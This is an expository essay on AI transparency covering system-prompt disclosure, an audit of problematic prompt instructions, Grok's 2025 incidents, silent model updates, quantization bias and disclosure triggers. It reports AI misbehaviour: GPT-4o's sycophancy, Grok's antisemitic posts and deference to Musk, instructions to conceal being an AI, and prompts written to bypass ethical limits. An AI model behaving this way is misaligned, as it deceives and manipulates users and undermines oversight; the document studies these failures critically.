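Because a prompt is in plain language, the public can judge it too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Claude Opus 5 could not have learned about this in training, so Anthropic put a notice in its prompt. In the part Willison quoted in August, Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, give a fair account without personal opinions, and link to Anthropic's statement. Readers can decide whether they are happy with a firm instructing its product on how to describe the firm's own dispute with the government. They could not have learned of the instruction from the weights or test scores.

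Prompts can also show a firm's policy changing. Anthropic's prompts once allowed Claude to write creative content with sexual or violent themes within limits. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that a version months later ruled out graphic sexual or violent writing entirely. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section that forbids reproducing song lyrics. Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics.

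Publishing a system prompt matters most when the prompt makes a well-behaved model act against its users, as *AISPA* warns can happen. A Shanghai court sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison after finding that they had written and modified system prompts to bypass the model's ethical limits and generate banned content for profit. Tests of the underlying model would not have revealed this, because the developers did not need to change the model.

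### An audit of 88 products

*AISPA*, published in July 2026, examined how common harmful instructions are in the prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. The prompts came from six GitHub repositories of leaked or published prompts. To check that the texts were genuine, the researchers asked the repositories' maintainers how they had collected them, and compared copies of the same product's prompt across repositories. Matching copies are good evidence only if they were collected separately, since one repository may have copied another.

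The researchers judged individual instructions, usually single sentences. They left out instructions that a product needs to function, such as one to save a user's preferences with a particular tool. They sorted the rest into eight subjects, including truthfulness, privacy and manipulation, and labelled each protective or problematic. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

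The audit found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the 88 products (38.6%). Its abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset has 2,420 labels because the researchers rejected some proposals and set aside 44 borderline labels. Only 74 of those 2,420 labels, about 3%, are problematic. The 38.6% figure therefore reflects many products with one or two bad lines each, usually in a prompt that also has many protective ones.

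The most common problems concerned users' control and affected 18.2% of products. Many of these products were coding assistants and other agents instructed to carry out their plans without asking the user first. Problems with truthfulness affected 14.8%. One assistant was forbidden to say that it was an AI, and another was instructed to work the user's personal information into replies without revealing that it had access to that information. In one of the borderline cases, the assistant was given the role of a friend and instructed never to suggest ending the conversation.

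These problems seem to have become rarer. The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth, though the samples were small, averaging about 17 products per period. Over the same two years, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, or roughly ten pages, which weakens the argument that anyone can read one.

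Anthropic came out best, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product and 0.1 problematic ones. Anthropic's own model proposed the labels, which may have introduced bias, although people reviewed them all and could add their own. A more serious problem is that the count of protective instructions tends to be higher for firms that write long prompts, and it misses any rule that a developer trains into the weights and leaves out of the prompt. The count of problematic instructions is more useful, because a firm cannot easily argue that its training makes up for them. Venice was the only firm whose prompts had more problematic instructions (3.0 per product) than protective ones (2.0).

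### Harmless-looking text

An auditor who reads a published system prompt can flag an instruction to hide that the assistant is an AI. Other prompts have harmful effects that nobody would guess from reading them. One example comes from a 2025 experiment by Neumann and colleagues, which compared putting facts about a person in the system prompt with putting the same facts in the user's message.

Each model described 50 demographic groups to audiences drawn from the same 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. The result for each group was the difference between its highest and lowest scores across audiences. A model that describes centrists the same way to every audience gets a result near zero for that group. Averaging the results over all the groups gave one bias score for audiences named in the system prompt and another for audiences named in the user's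 message.

The largest difference was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose system prompt score was 0.335 higher. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as people who preserve economic inequality. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model described them as people who lack the courage to defend the nation. When users gave the same identities in their own messages, both got nearly the same neutral description. The difference was 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o, and close to zero (−0.003) for GPT-4o mini. These are all 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

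In the experiment, the system prompt that gave the user's identity also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The version with the identity in the user's message had no such instruction, so some of the difference may come from the instruction rather than the position of the information. The prompt looks like an ordinary attempt to personalise answers. An auditor who read it would learn that the deployer gives the model the user's identity, which she would need to know to test the effect. If she didn't run that test, she would probably let the prompt pass.

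### What users want to see

In a user study, Neumann and colleagues showed 109 people real excerpts from system prompts and asked what access they would want. Only 11.9% had been completely unaware that such instructions exist. About 89% wanted at least some transparency, even though 73% thought publishing prompts carried real security risks. But only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary.

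Sixty percent of respondents wanted the information when they first used a product, and 55% wanted it when the system was updated. These are stated preferences from a small group, 44% of whom used AI every day, and people who ask for information in a survey may not read it later. Still, a single published copy of a prompt would not inform those who wanted to hear about updates.

### Whether models follow their prompts

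The usual case for publishing system prompts assumes that the model follows its prompt. In their study of prompt governance, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and sorted their claims about system prompts under eight goals, such as aligning a model with certain values, keeping its behaviour stable and making it secure. For every goal, some papers reported that prompts help and others reported that they fall short.

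Some experiments found that stating values in a prompt reduces unsafe answers, while others found that models break explicit safety rules. Some researchers reported that ranking instructions by authority keeps behaviour consistent, but others found that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy and sometimes follow a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one. Models can lose track of instructions in long conversations, and reordering the instructions can change the answers. Defensive instructions can block many attacks, but attackers can also use a system prompt to make a model misbehave.

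Neumann and colleagues argue that policymakers who rely on prompts assume that the text reveals what its writer intended and predicts what the model will do. They conclude that neither assumption holds reliably. A firm can therefore meet a disclosure rule with a carefully drafted prompt while its product behaves differently, which they call a "compliance illusion". A regulator who approves the prompt certifies the firm's intentions but learns little about how the product behaves. US federal purchasing guidance, for instance, lets a vendor offer its prompt as evidence of political neutrality but does not specify how to test the prompt's effect.

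Suppose the regulator orders the insurer to add a sentence to the prompt telling the assistant always to state the claims deadline. The insurer adds it, and the regulator reads the new prompt and closes the case. A customer then exchanges forty messages with the assistant about her kitchen floor, the model stops following the instruction, and she misses the deadline even though the insurer did everything the regulator asked.

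The review collects claims without weighing them, so a careful experiment on many models can appear beside a remark about one application. Most of the papers tested models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may follow instructions better. Neumann and colleagues reply that even with better models, a system prompt's text would not be evidence of how a system with several layers of instructions behaves.

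That reply is more convincing for good instructions than for bad ones. A sentence telling the assistant to be fair is weak evidence that it is fair. The line about waiting for a plumber is strong evidence against the insurer even if the model follows it only half the time, because some customers will still get the advice and the insurer intended all of them to. Published prompts are therefore better for catching firms that give bad instructions than for certifying firms that give good ones.

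### Change logs and instruction tests

Neumann and colleagues would still have overseers examine prompts, but alongside records of changes and tests of behaviour. The records matter because the current text does not show which rules a firm has removed. To discourage dependence, Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to talk. Fable 5.1's prompt drops those rules. Someone who read only the new prompt would not notice the change, but it is easy to find in Willison's daily log. He has an OpenAI model summarise each change because he does not trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. The log does not show whether Anthropic abandoned the rules, trained them into the weights or moved them into an unpublished block.

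Logs also help people see where a product is heading. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Drew Breunig argues that successive prompts show that models and products keep changing and that the instructions have to keep up. He worked from a copy in a collection of leaked prompts. A dated log of the insurer's prompt would also give a court the version in use on the day the customer asked her question.

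The simplest way to test what an instruction does is to remove it, ask the same questions again and compare the answers, a method known as ablation. An auditor could ask the claims assistant the same 200 questions about burst pipes with and without the plumber line in its prompt. If 60 answers leave out the deadline with the line and only 10 without it, the line causes most of the omissions. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, she would need to ask enough questions to be sure that the difference was not chance.

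Ablation, or removing one instruction at a time, can miss a bad effect that two instructions each cause, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination would solve this, but a prompt with 20 instructions has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, compared with 21 versions for ablation (the full prompt and 20 shortened ones). An auditor would have to choose which pairs to test, and reading the prompt would help her choose.

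Outside testers also need access to the real system. They can paste Anthropic's published prompt into an API request, but it would lack the tool descriptions and feature blocks that the Claude app adds. The results would be a fair guide to what the published instructions do, but a poorer guide to how the app behaves.

### Grok's three bad months

Grok is available as a chatbot and as an account on the social network X that replies publicly to users' posts. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which makes Grok. Faults in Grok's instructions caused public scandals in February, May and July 2025, and xAI explained each of them in posts on X.

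In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users who switched on its visible reasoning noticed a reference in it to an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out. (The Future of Life Institute dates the episode to February 2024, before Grok 3 existed.) xAI said at the time that it deliberately did not protect its prompts, so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

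An up-to-date public copy of the prompt would have exposed this fault as soon as the line was added. Readers could have seen the problem with an instruction to ignore criticism of the owner without testing the model. xAI's policy of not hiding prompts had nearly the same effect, but only because someone happened to ask a question that revealed the instruction. However, an employee who changed the live prompt without telling anyone might not have updated a public copy.

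On 14 May the Grok account began answering unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that early that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, tighten its review of changes and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day. The first published prompts included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

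In this case, a public prompt would have done little to speed up discovery, because anyone reading the replies could see within hours that something was wrong. The public did not know the cause, and xAI's statement described the inserted instruction without quoting it. A public copy would have included the instruction only if software had copied the live prompt automatically, since a person who evades internal review is unlikely to publish the change. xAI kept its promise to publish by updating the repository by hand, which would not have revealed the change that prompted the promise.

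On 8 July the Grok account posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The public prompts already contained a warning sign, a line xAI had recently added telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge reported on the line on 7 July, a day before the worst posts. The change history that Neumann and colleagues reproduce shows that xAI deleted the line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July.

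Yet xAI did not blame that line. It said on 12 July that an update to code that feeds the account had been live for 16 hours and had reintroduced old instructions, and that it had run ablations to find the ones responsible. One of these instructions told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the repository's published history. He called for xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it changes a prompt, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

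Another instruction xAI blamed told Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. Most readers would see this as ordinary politeness, and it probably does no harm in replies about gardening. It became dangerous because Grok was replying in public to people with extremist views. An overseer with the complete prompt on 7 July would have found the line about offending people, but would have needed to test Grok on hostile posts to find the problem with the line about tone.

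Reading the complete prompt would not have been enough to find the next fault. Within days of Grok 4's release on 9 July, users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. xAI explained that the model knew it was an xAI product and tried to match the company's views. This could happen without any faulty instruction in the prompt. On 15 July xAI added a line telling Grok to answer from independent analysis, whatever Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. Outsiders found the fault by watching what Grok searched for, and the public change log then showed them the remedy. *AISPA* correctly found no problematic instructions in its copy of the Grok 4 prompt, but that finding would not have alerted anyone to the searches.

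The repository was still incomplete after July. In August 2025, journalists reported on prompts that xAI had accidentally exposed for several Grok personas. *AISPA* recounts that one of these prompts made Grok a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret global cabal controls the world. That November, the Future of Life Institute listed the contents of xAI's repository, and the list included no persona prompts.

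## Runtime configuration and unannounced changes

The home insurer could publish its entire system prompt, log every edit to it, and still be running a different assistant in October from the one it ran in September. The developer might have retrained the model, the host might have compressed it, and a router might have started sending some questions to a cheaper one. The runtime configuration consists of the settings around the weights and the prompt, which are filters, routing, numerical precision, tools and reasoning limits. A firm can change any of these, or swap the model itself, without changing the model's name or the prompt. An undisclosed change of this kind can be a silent update.

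### Names that point to new models

When customers request a model through an alias, the developer can move them all to a new model by editing one entry. Customers can avoid this by requesting a fixed snapshot, if they know which names are fixed. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied put versions or dates in model names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one version. Two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases.

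DeepSeek put out ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months and recorded them in public notes, so an insurer that read the notes would have known about them. In 2024 the firm upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to a new model, DeepSeek-V2.5, and kept the old names so that customers' software would still work. In their scoring, Abraham and Bucknall treat a change as silent unless a disclosure ties it to a named version and a date, so DeepSeek's upgrades were probably not silent by that standard.

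In their release notes, most developers announce products better than they describe changes. Eight of the nine publish a changelog, but at most four describe how an existing model's behaviour has changed, and only two flag changes that matter for safety. Chatbot users get even less information, since none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

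The choice of host can also change what a model name refers to. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer versions. An insurer that moved from OpenAI's API to Azure, which adds a content filter, could see new refusals even if it kept the same model and prompt.

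### Routing to another model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, after people who had chosen GPT-4o complained, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applies to single messages and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic, which is broader than acute distress.

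OpenAI had therefore disclosed the rule but not each use of it. A woman who selected GPT-4o and wrote about her divorce could get one reply from a different model and never think to ask which model wrote it. It is debatable whether this harmed her, since OpenAI chose the other model because it follows safety guidelines more consistently. But a researcher reading her chats to study GPT-4o's advice on divorce would attribute that reply to the wrong model.

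Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, shows how a firm can make individual model switches visible. On 12 February 2026, a paying subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. According to the user's forum post, *Ask HN* (2026), the logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that work resembling a cyberattack may fall back to GPT-5.2, and that automated detection can mistake legitimate work for misuse. The user said they had already verified their identity with OpenAI to avoid being rerouted.

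*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a third-party blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that by the end of April Codex displayed a notice when it switched models. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI now tells users when a request needs extra safety checks and offers to retry it on a faster, possibly less capable model. Users therefore learn about the checks before the answer arrives and can choose whether to switch models.

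### Filters, tools and reasoning limits

A safety filter typically gives each message a risk score and acts when the score passes a cut-off. If the host lowers the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6, the filter stops more messages even though the model stays the same. Some of OpenAI's safeguards also depend on recent activity in the customer's account, so two customers can send the same question and get different treatment. An auditor who tests the system from a new account may never trigger a safeguard that an established customer encounters every day.

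Tool access affects what information the model can retrieve. If the developer switches off web search, the claims assistant may miss an insurance rule newer than its training data but sound just as confident.

Reasoning limits control how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster, but it makes the model more likely to miss something, such as an exclusion on page 40 of a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents test results at the high reasoning setting and notes that the setting varies in ChatGPT, up to high. The published scores therefore describe the best case, and users cannot tell from them how well the model performs in ordinary use.

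### Compression

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values, and with it the largest rounding error. Compressed versions often keep some parts of a model at higher precision, so the label on the file is only approximate. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured an average of 5.2 bits per weight in a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B labelled 4-bit, and 2.8 in a version labelled 2-bit.

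Rounding can change one behaviour and leave another intact. Suppose a model favours refusing a request over complying by a margin *m*, and rounding adds random noise of typical size σ to that margin. On Ferrara's account, the noise reverses the choice with probability Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ gives the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below a value. If the margin is six times the noise, the choice flips about once in a billion cases. Removing one bit of precision doubles the noise, so the margin is only three times the noise and the choice flips in about 0.13% of cases. If the margin only equals the noise to begin with, removing a bit raises the flip rate from 16% to 31%.

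Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so Ferrara expects refusals to have wide margins. He expects narrow margins for avoiding stereotypes in free-form answers, which developers rarely train for. To test this, he gave compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B standard short tests and open questions. The open questions covered 13 social categories and were in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In one question, a landlord asks about tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. Another AI model judged whether each answer endorsed a stereotype.

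| Qwen3.6-27B, average bits per weight | 16 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Correct on a general knowledge test | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotypes in open answers, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | no score | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotypes in open answers, Qwen3-8B as judge | no score | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

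The study is missing two scores, and without a result for the 16-bit model it cannot show whether that model would also have produced stereotypes in a quarter of its open answers. It does show that a compressed model can pass the usual tests while giving many stereotyped answers. Ferrara calls the rise with compression provisional because it is clear with one judge and nearly flat with the other. He nonetheless writes in the abstract that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased", which these figures do not establish.

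A separate test of biased text gives better evidence that compression matters. With Claude as judge, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits, and it also rose with Qwen as judge. On Google's Gemma-4-31B, the stereotype rate in open answers rose from 27.6% at 4.9 bits to 31.7% at 2.2 bits. Any changes in five smaller models were within the margin of error. Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate on Qwen, according to the Qwen judge, but barely changed it on Gemma.

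Average scores can also stay the same while individual answers change. If the original and the compressed model each get 800 out of 1,000 questions right, they may have failed on different questions. A customer who got the correct deadline last week could get the wrong one today. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources, and none reported how often a compressed model and its original disagreed on the same item. The paper makes no claim about how common this omission is in the field.

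The effects of compression can also vary by language. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, applied five compression methods and found that English results changed less than those in other languages on a question-answering test of bias and on harmful instructions. On a simpler test of stereotypes, English results changed more than French ones. An auditor who tested a compressed claims assistant only in English could therefore miss a change that affects the insurer's Spanish-speaking customers.

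In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), an article based on the research, Ferrara asks regulators to require that evaluations state the precision and configuration of the version tested and include open-ended questions in several languages. Ferrara also claims that labels misstate compression by a factor of three to 14, but in the paper that range is how much compression shrinks a model, and the labels are off by 11 to 40%. Hosts could state precision with little effort. Together AI already lists the format of each model it serves, and Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the other six hosts in their sample have chosen not to.

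### What the developers' post-mortems reveal

Outsiders usually see only that the answers have got worse, so the best evidence of which layer of the system failed comes from the firms' own accounts, although a firm can choose what to include. The most detailed accounts concern OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to further training that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Several changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but together they may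 have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. On the Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout the update, the prompt edit and the return to the earlier version, which began on the Monday and took about a day.

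OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes from then on, and its record has since improved. Its *Model Release Notes* lists an edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality instructions on 22 January 2026. On 10 February, OpenAI announced another change to the model, in both ChatGPT and the API, with answers that were "more measured and grounded in tone". An insurer using the model would know when it changed, but would have to run its own tests to find out whether its assistant now explained policy exclusions differently. Documentation can also arrive late. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better on 3 October 2025, but didn't publish the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October.

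Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces faults in August and September 2025 to the infrastructure that serves the company's models. In one, a router began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long documents. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far worse, and two days later the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Because the router tended to keep a user on the same server, a few people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. On Amazon Bedrock, the error never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

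The other two faults affected how the software picked each next token. A faulty setting occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. Anthropic also rewrote its selection code because two steps used different numerical precision and could select different tokens as the most probable. The rewrite exposed a bug that sometimes made another piece of software return completely wrong candidates. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the claims assistant lost the "60" in "60 days" this way, the customer would get a wrong deadline even though nothing was wrong with the model, prompt or policy file.

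Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had been complaining since early August. The status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September gave the dates of a fault that had begun on 5 August.

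Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes three further faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 to causes outside the model. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning setting to make the product faster, and explained this in a message inside the product. It then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its choices. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing found no problem, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

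Customers who used the same models through the API had none of these problems, so a regulator who tested Claude there would have found nothing wrong. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) reports that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though the company did not confirm every claim.

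| Fault | When it was live | Layer | Why internal tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24–29 April 2025 | Weights | No test for sycophancy |
| Claude requests reached the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some hosts | Router | No continuous testing of the live service |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Serving software | No check for unexpected characters |
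| Claude picked wrong tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Serving software | The bug came and went |
| Claude Code reasoned less | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Reasoning limit | Tests found a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code forgot its reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Conversation handling | Two internal experiments masked it |
| Claude Code wrote worse code | 16–20 April 2026 | System prompt | The test set was too narrow |

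### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and codes often require firms to report a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves test scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the system refuses, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have before. The firm must evaluate the system again in full.
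- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold, even if the system's abilities stay the same. The firm must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the firm changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer. The firm must log the change within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

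The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably not have set off the capability trigger. OpenAI's tests looked good, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas flattery harms ordinary ones. The component trigger would not have applied to the update either, because its list covers the parts around the model and not the weights. It would have applied two days later, when OpenAI edited the system prompt, so OpenAI would have had to log its remedy but not the change that made the remedy necessary.

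The remaining trigger, drift, might well have worked, since some testers had noticed a change in tone. That would have depended on the threshold and on whether the fixed prompts included some from people seeking approval for bad decisions. Even then, OpenAI would only have had to describe the update, which it considered subtle, and could have done so in one bland sentence.

A simple fix would be to treat any change of weights under an existing name as a component change. Even an entry without details would then have given a date, and a user whose chatbot had suddenly started praising everything could have linked the praise to the update. The Claude faults of 2025 suggest also extending the trigger, which already covers routing, to the serving software, where two of the three faults arose. A log would have helped with the third, since Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect the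 surge of complaints on 29 August with the traffic change it had made that day.

### Objections to the triggers

Adding weights and serving software would make the logs much longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* has entries on consecutive days in October 2026, one for a new model and one for email and calendar plugins, and few customers would read a list that also included every server update. But the insurer can still consult the log when complaints rise. Software could pick out the entries for the models an insurer uses, though only two of the nine developers publish their changelogs in a form that makes this easy. Firms could reserve direct notices to customers for changes that meet the drift or capability trigger.

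Gaming is harder to prevent. A firm that knows the test prompts can keep its answers to them steady while the system's other behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. Outsiders would also need permission to run the tests. Six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or could be read that way, so the proposal includes legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. The component trigger does not depend on test prompts, which is a good reason to keep it despite the longer logs, but it relies on the firm to record its changes honestly.

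Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. If a model gets about 80% of a 1,000-question test right, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a three-point drop could be due to chance. A low threshold would therefore produce false alarms, while a high one would miss changes like the word limit in Claude Code. Firms could also stay below any threshold by making small changes. Under a five-point threshold, five successive two-point changes would add up to ten points without any of them crossing it. Comparing each version with the last one the firm fully evaluated, rather than the one just before it, would prevent this.

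Abraham and Bucknall answer the general objection that reporting is burdensome by pointing to aviation, medicines and medical devices, which all have formal rules for reporting changes. Regulators in those fields also had to choose specific numbers for their rules. The comparison is weaker on speed, because an aircraft maker rarely needs to change a design within hours of discovering a new kind of attack.

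Firms need to be able to change security filters quickly. Waiting for approval would leave a system open to attack, and publishing each new rule at once would show attackers how to avoid the filter. However, the component trigger requires only a log entry within a fixed period, so the firm can change the filter first. The entry could give the date, the products affected and the general purpose, such as preventing cyber misuse, and leave out the rule itself.

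People whose requests the filter stops or reroutes have a more urgent claim to be told. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that its monitors might affect security professionals while the company adjusted them, and Vaughan counts dozens of false alarms reported by Codex users. Immediate notice also helps an attacker, who learns that the filter caught his request and can try again with different wording. But he can often infer this from a refusal or a weaker answer. Without notice, a programmer with a legitimate task may spend an afternoon looking for the fault in her own code.

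## Disclosing base models, training data, software and hosts

A log of changes is useful only to someone who knows what the system consisted of beforehand. The home insurer offers its claims assistant under its own name, but its suppliers have probably never told it which earlier model the assistant descends from, what data the developer used to train it, or what software the host runs. If the insurance regulator asked for this information, the insurer probably couldn't provide it.

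### Responsibility along the supply chain

According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that AI systems have become complex and modular, so many organisations share responsibility for building and running them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may never learn of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely to protect commercial secrets. The claims assistant's host, for instance, knows how far it has compressed the weights but may not tell the insurer. A supplier may also create a risk without realising it. For example, a developer might add an instruction to keep answers short without foreseeing that an insurer will use the model to explain exclusions. Finally, some risks arise only when components from different suppliers work together. The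 insurer's search tool might return long passages and its model might overlook whatever comes last in them, yet each supplier could test its own part and find nothing wrong.

The paper suggests that each firm in the chain should bear responsibility according to its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, without excusing the firm that uses the system. A court could apply this standard only if it knew who the suppliers were, and the deployer may not know.

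### How a software bill of materials works

Software companies faced a similar problem before AI. A typical program includes code from other developers, which includes code from still others. A software bill of materials is a nested list of these components that other programs can read. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies issued the current guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

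The guidance has 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, including who compiled it, when, and with what tool. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) and hashing method.

Suppose the tool that opens claims in the insurer's register contains 200 packages, and someone reports a security flaw in version 3.1 of a package that reads PDF files. The insurer's scanner searches its component lists for that version and immediately finds the register tool. The tool's producer can then send a notice explaining whether the flaw matters there, since the tool may never use the faulty function. If the package is not on any list, the insurer should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect it. That conclusion is reliable only if the lists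 are complete, so CISA wants them to include the components of components, at every level.

Authors who leave a field empty should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it. The 2021 version of the guidance did not distinguish between the two. Authors should also issue a new list for every new version. This is difficult for cloud software, which changes so often that the lists could overwhelm both sender and recipient. Most AI assistants, including the insurer's, run in the cloud.

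### What AI adds to the list

CISA treats AI as software, so its fields apply to AI systems, but this guidance adds none for models or datasets. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May, provides those fields. It has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The table compares the main fields.

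| Information | Software component (CISA) | Model (G7) | Dataset (G7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version | Release number, or "unknown" | Release number and date | No field |
| Maker | One organisation | One or more, including firms that fine-tuned the model | Creator and sources, under provenance |
| Hash | Of the program file | Of the weights or model file | Of the dataset file |
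| Licence | Yes | Yes, including whether the weights, data or training are open | Yes |
| Ancestry | Which components contain which | Earlier models, as part of a general description | Datasets from which it derives |
| Content | No field | Architecture, training techniques, known limitations | Subject, format, statistics, sensitivity |

The G7 agencies made none of these elements mandatory, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as the technology changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The current list's infrastructure group covers the software and hardware that run the system but has no element for the company that operates them. None of the 50 elements names the system prompt or the numerical precision of the weights.

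Firms usually exchange software lists in one of two file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that both formats can now record models, datasets, provenance, lineage and licences. For example, an SPDX entry for a dataset can record known biases, and a CycloneDX entry for a model can include a model card with test results and limitations. Neither format determines which of these facts a firm must supply.

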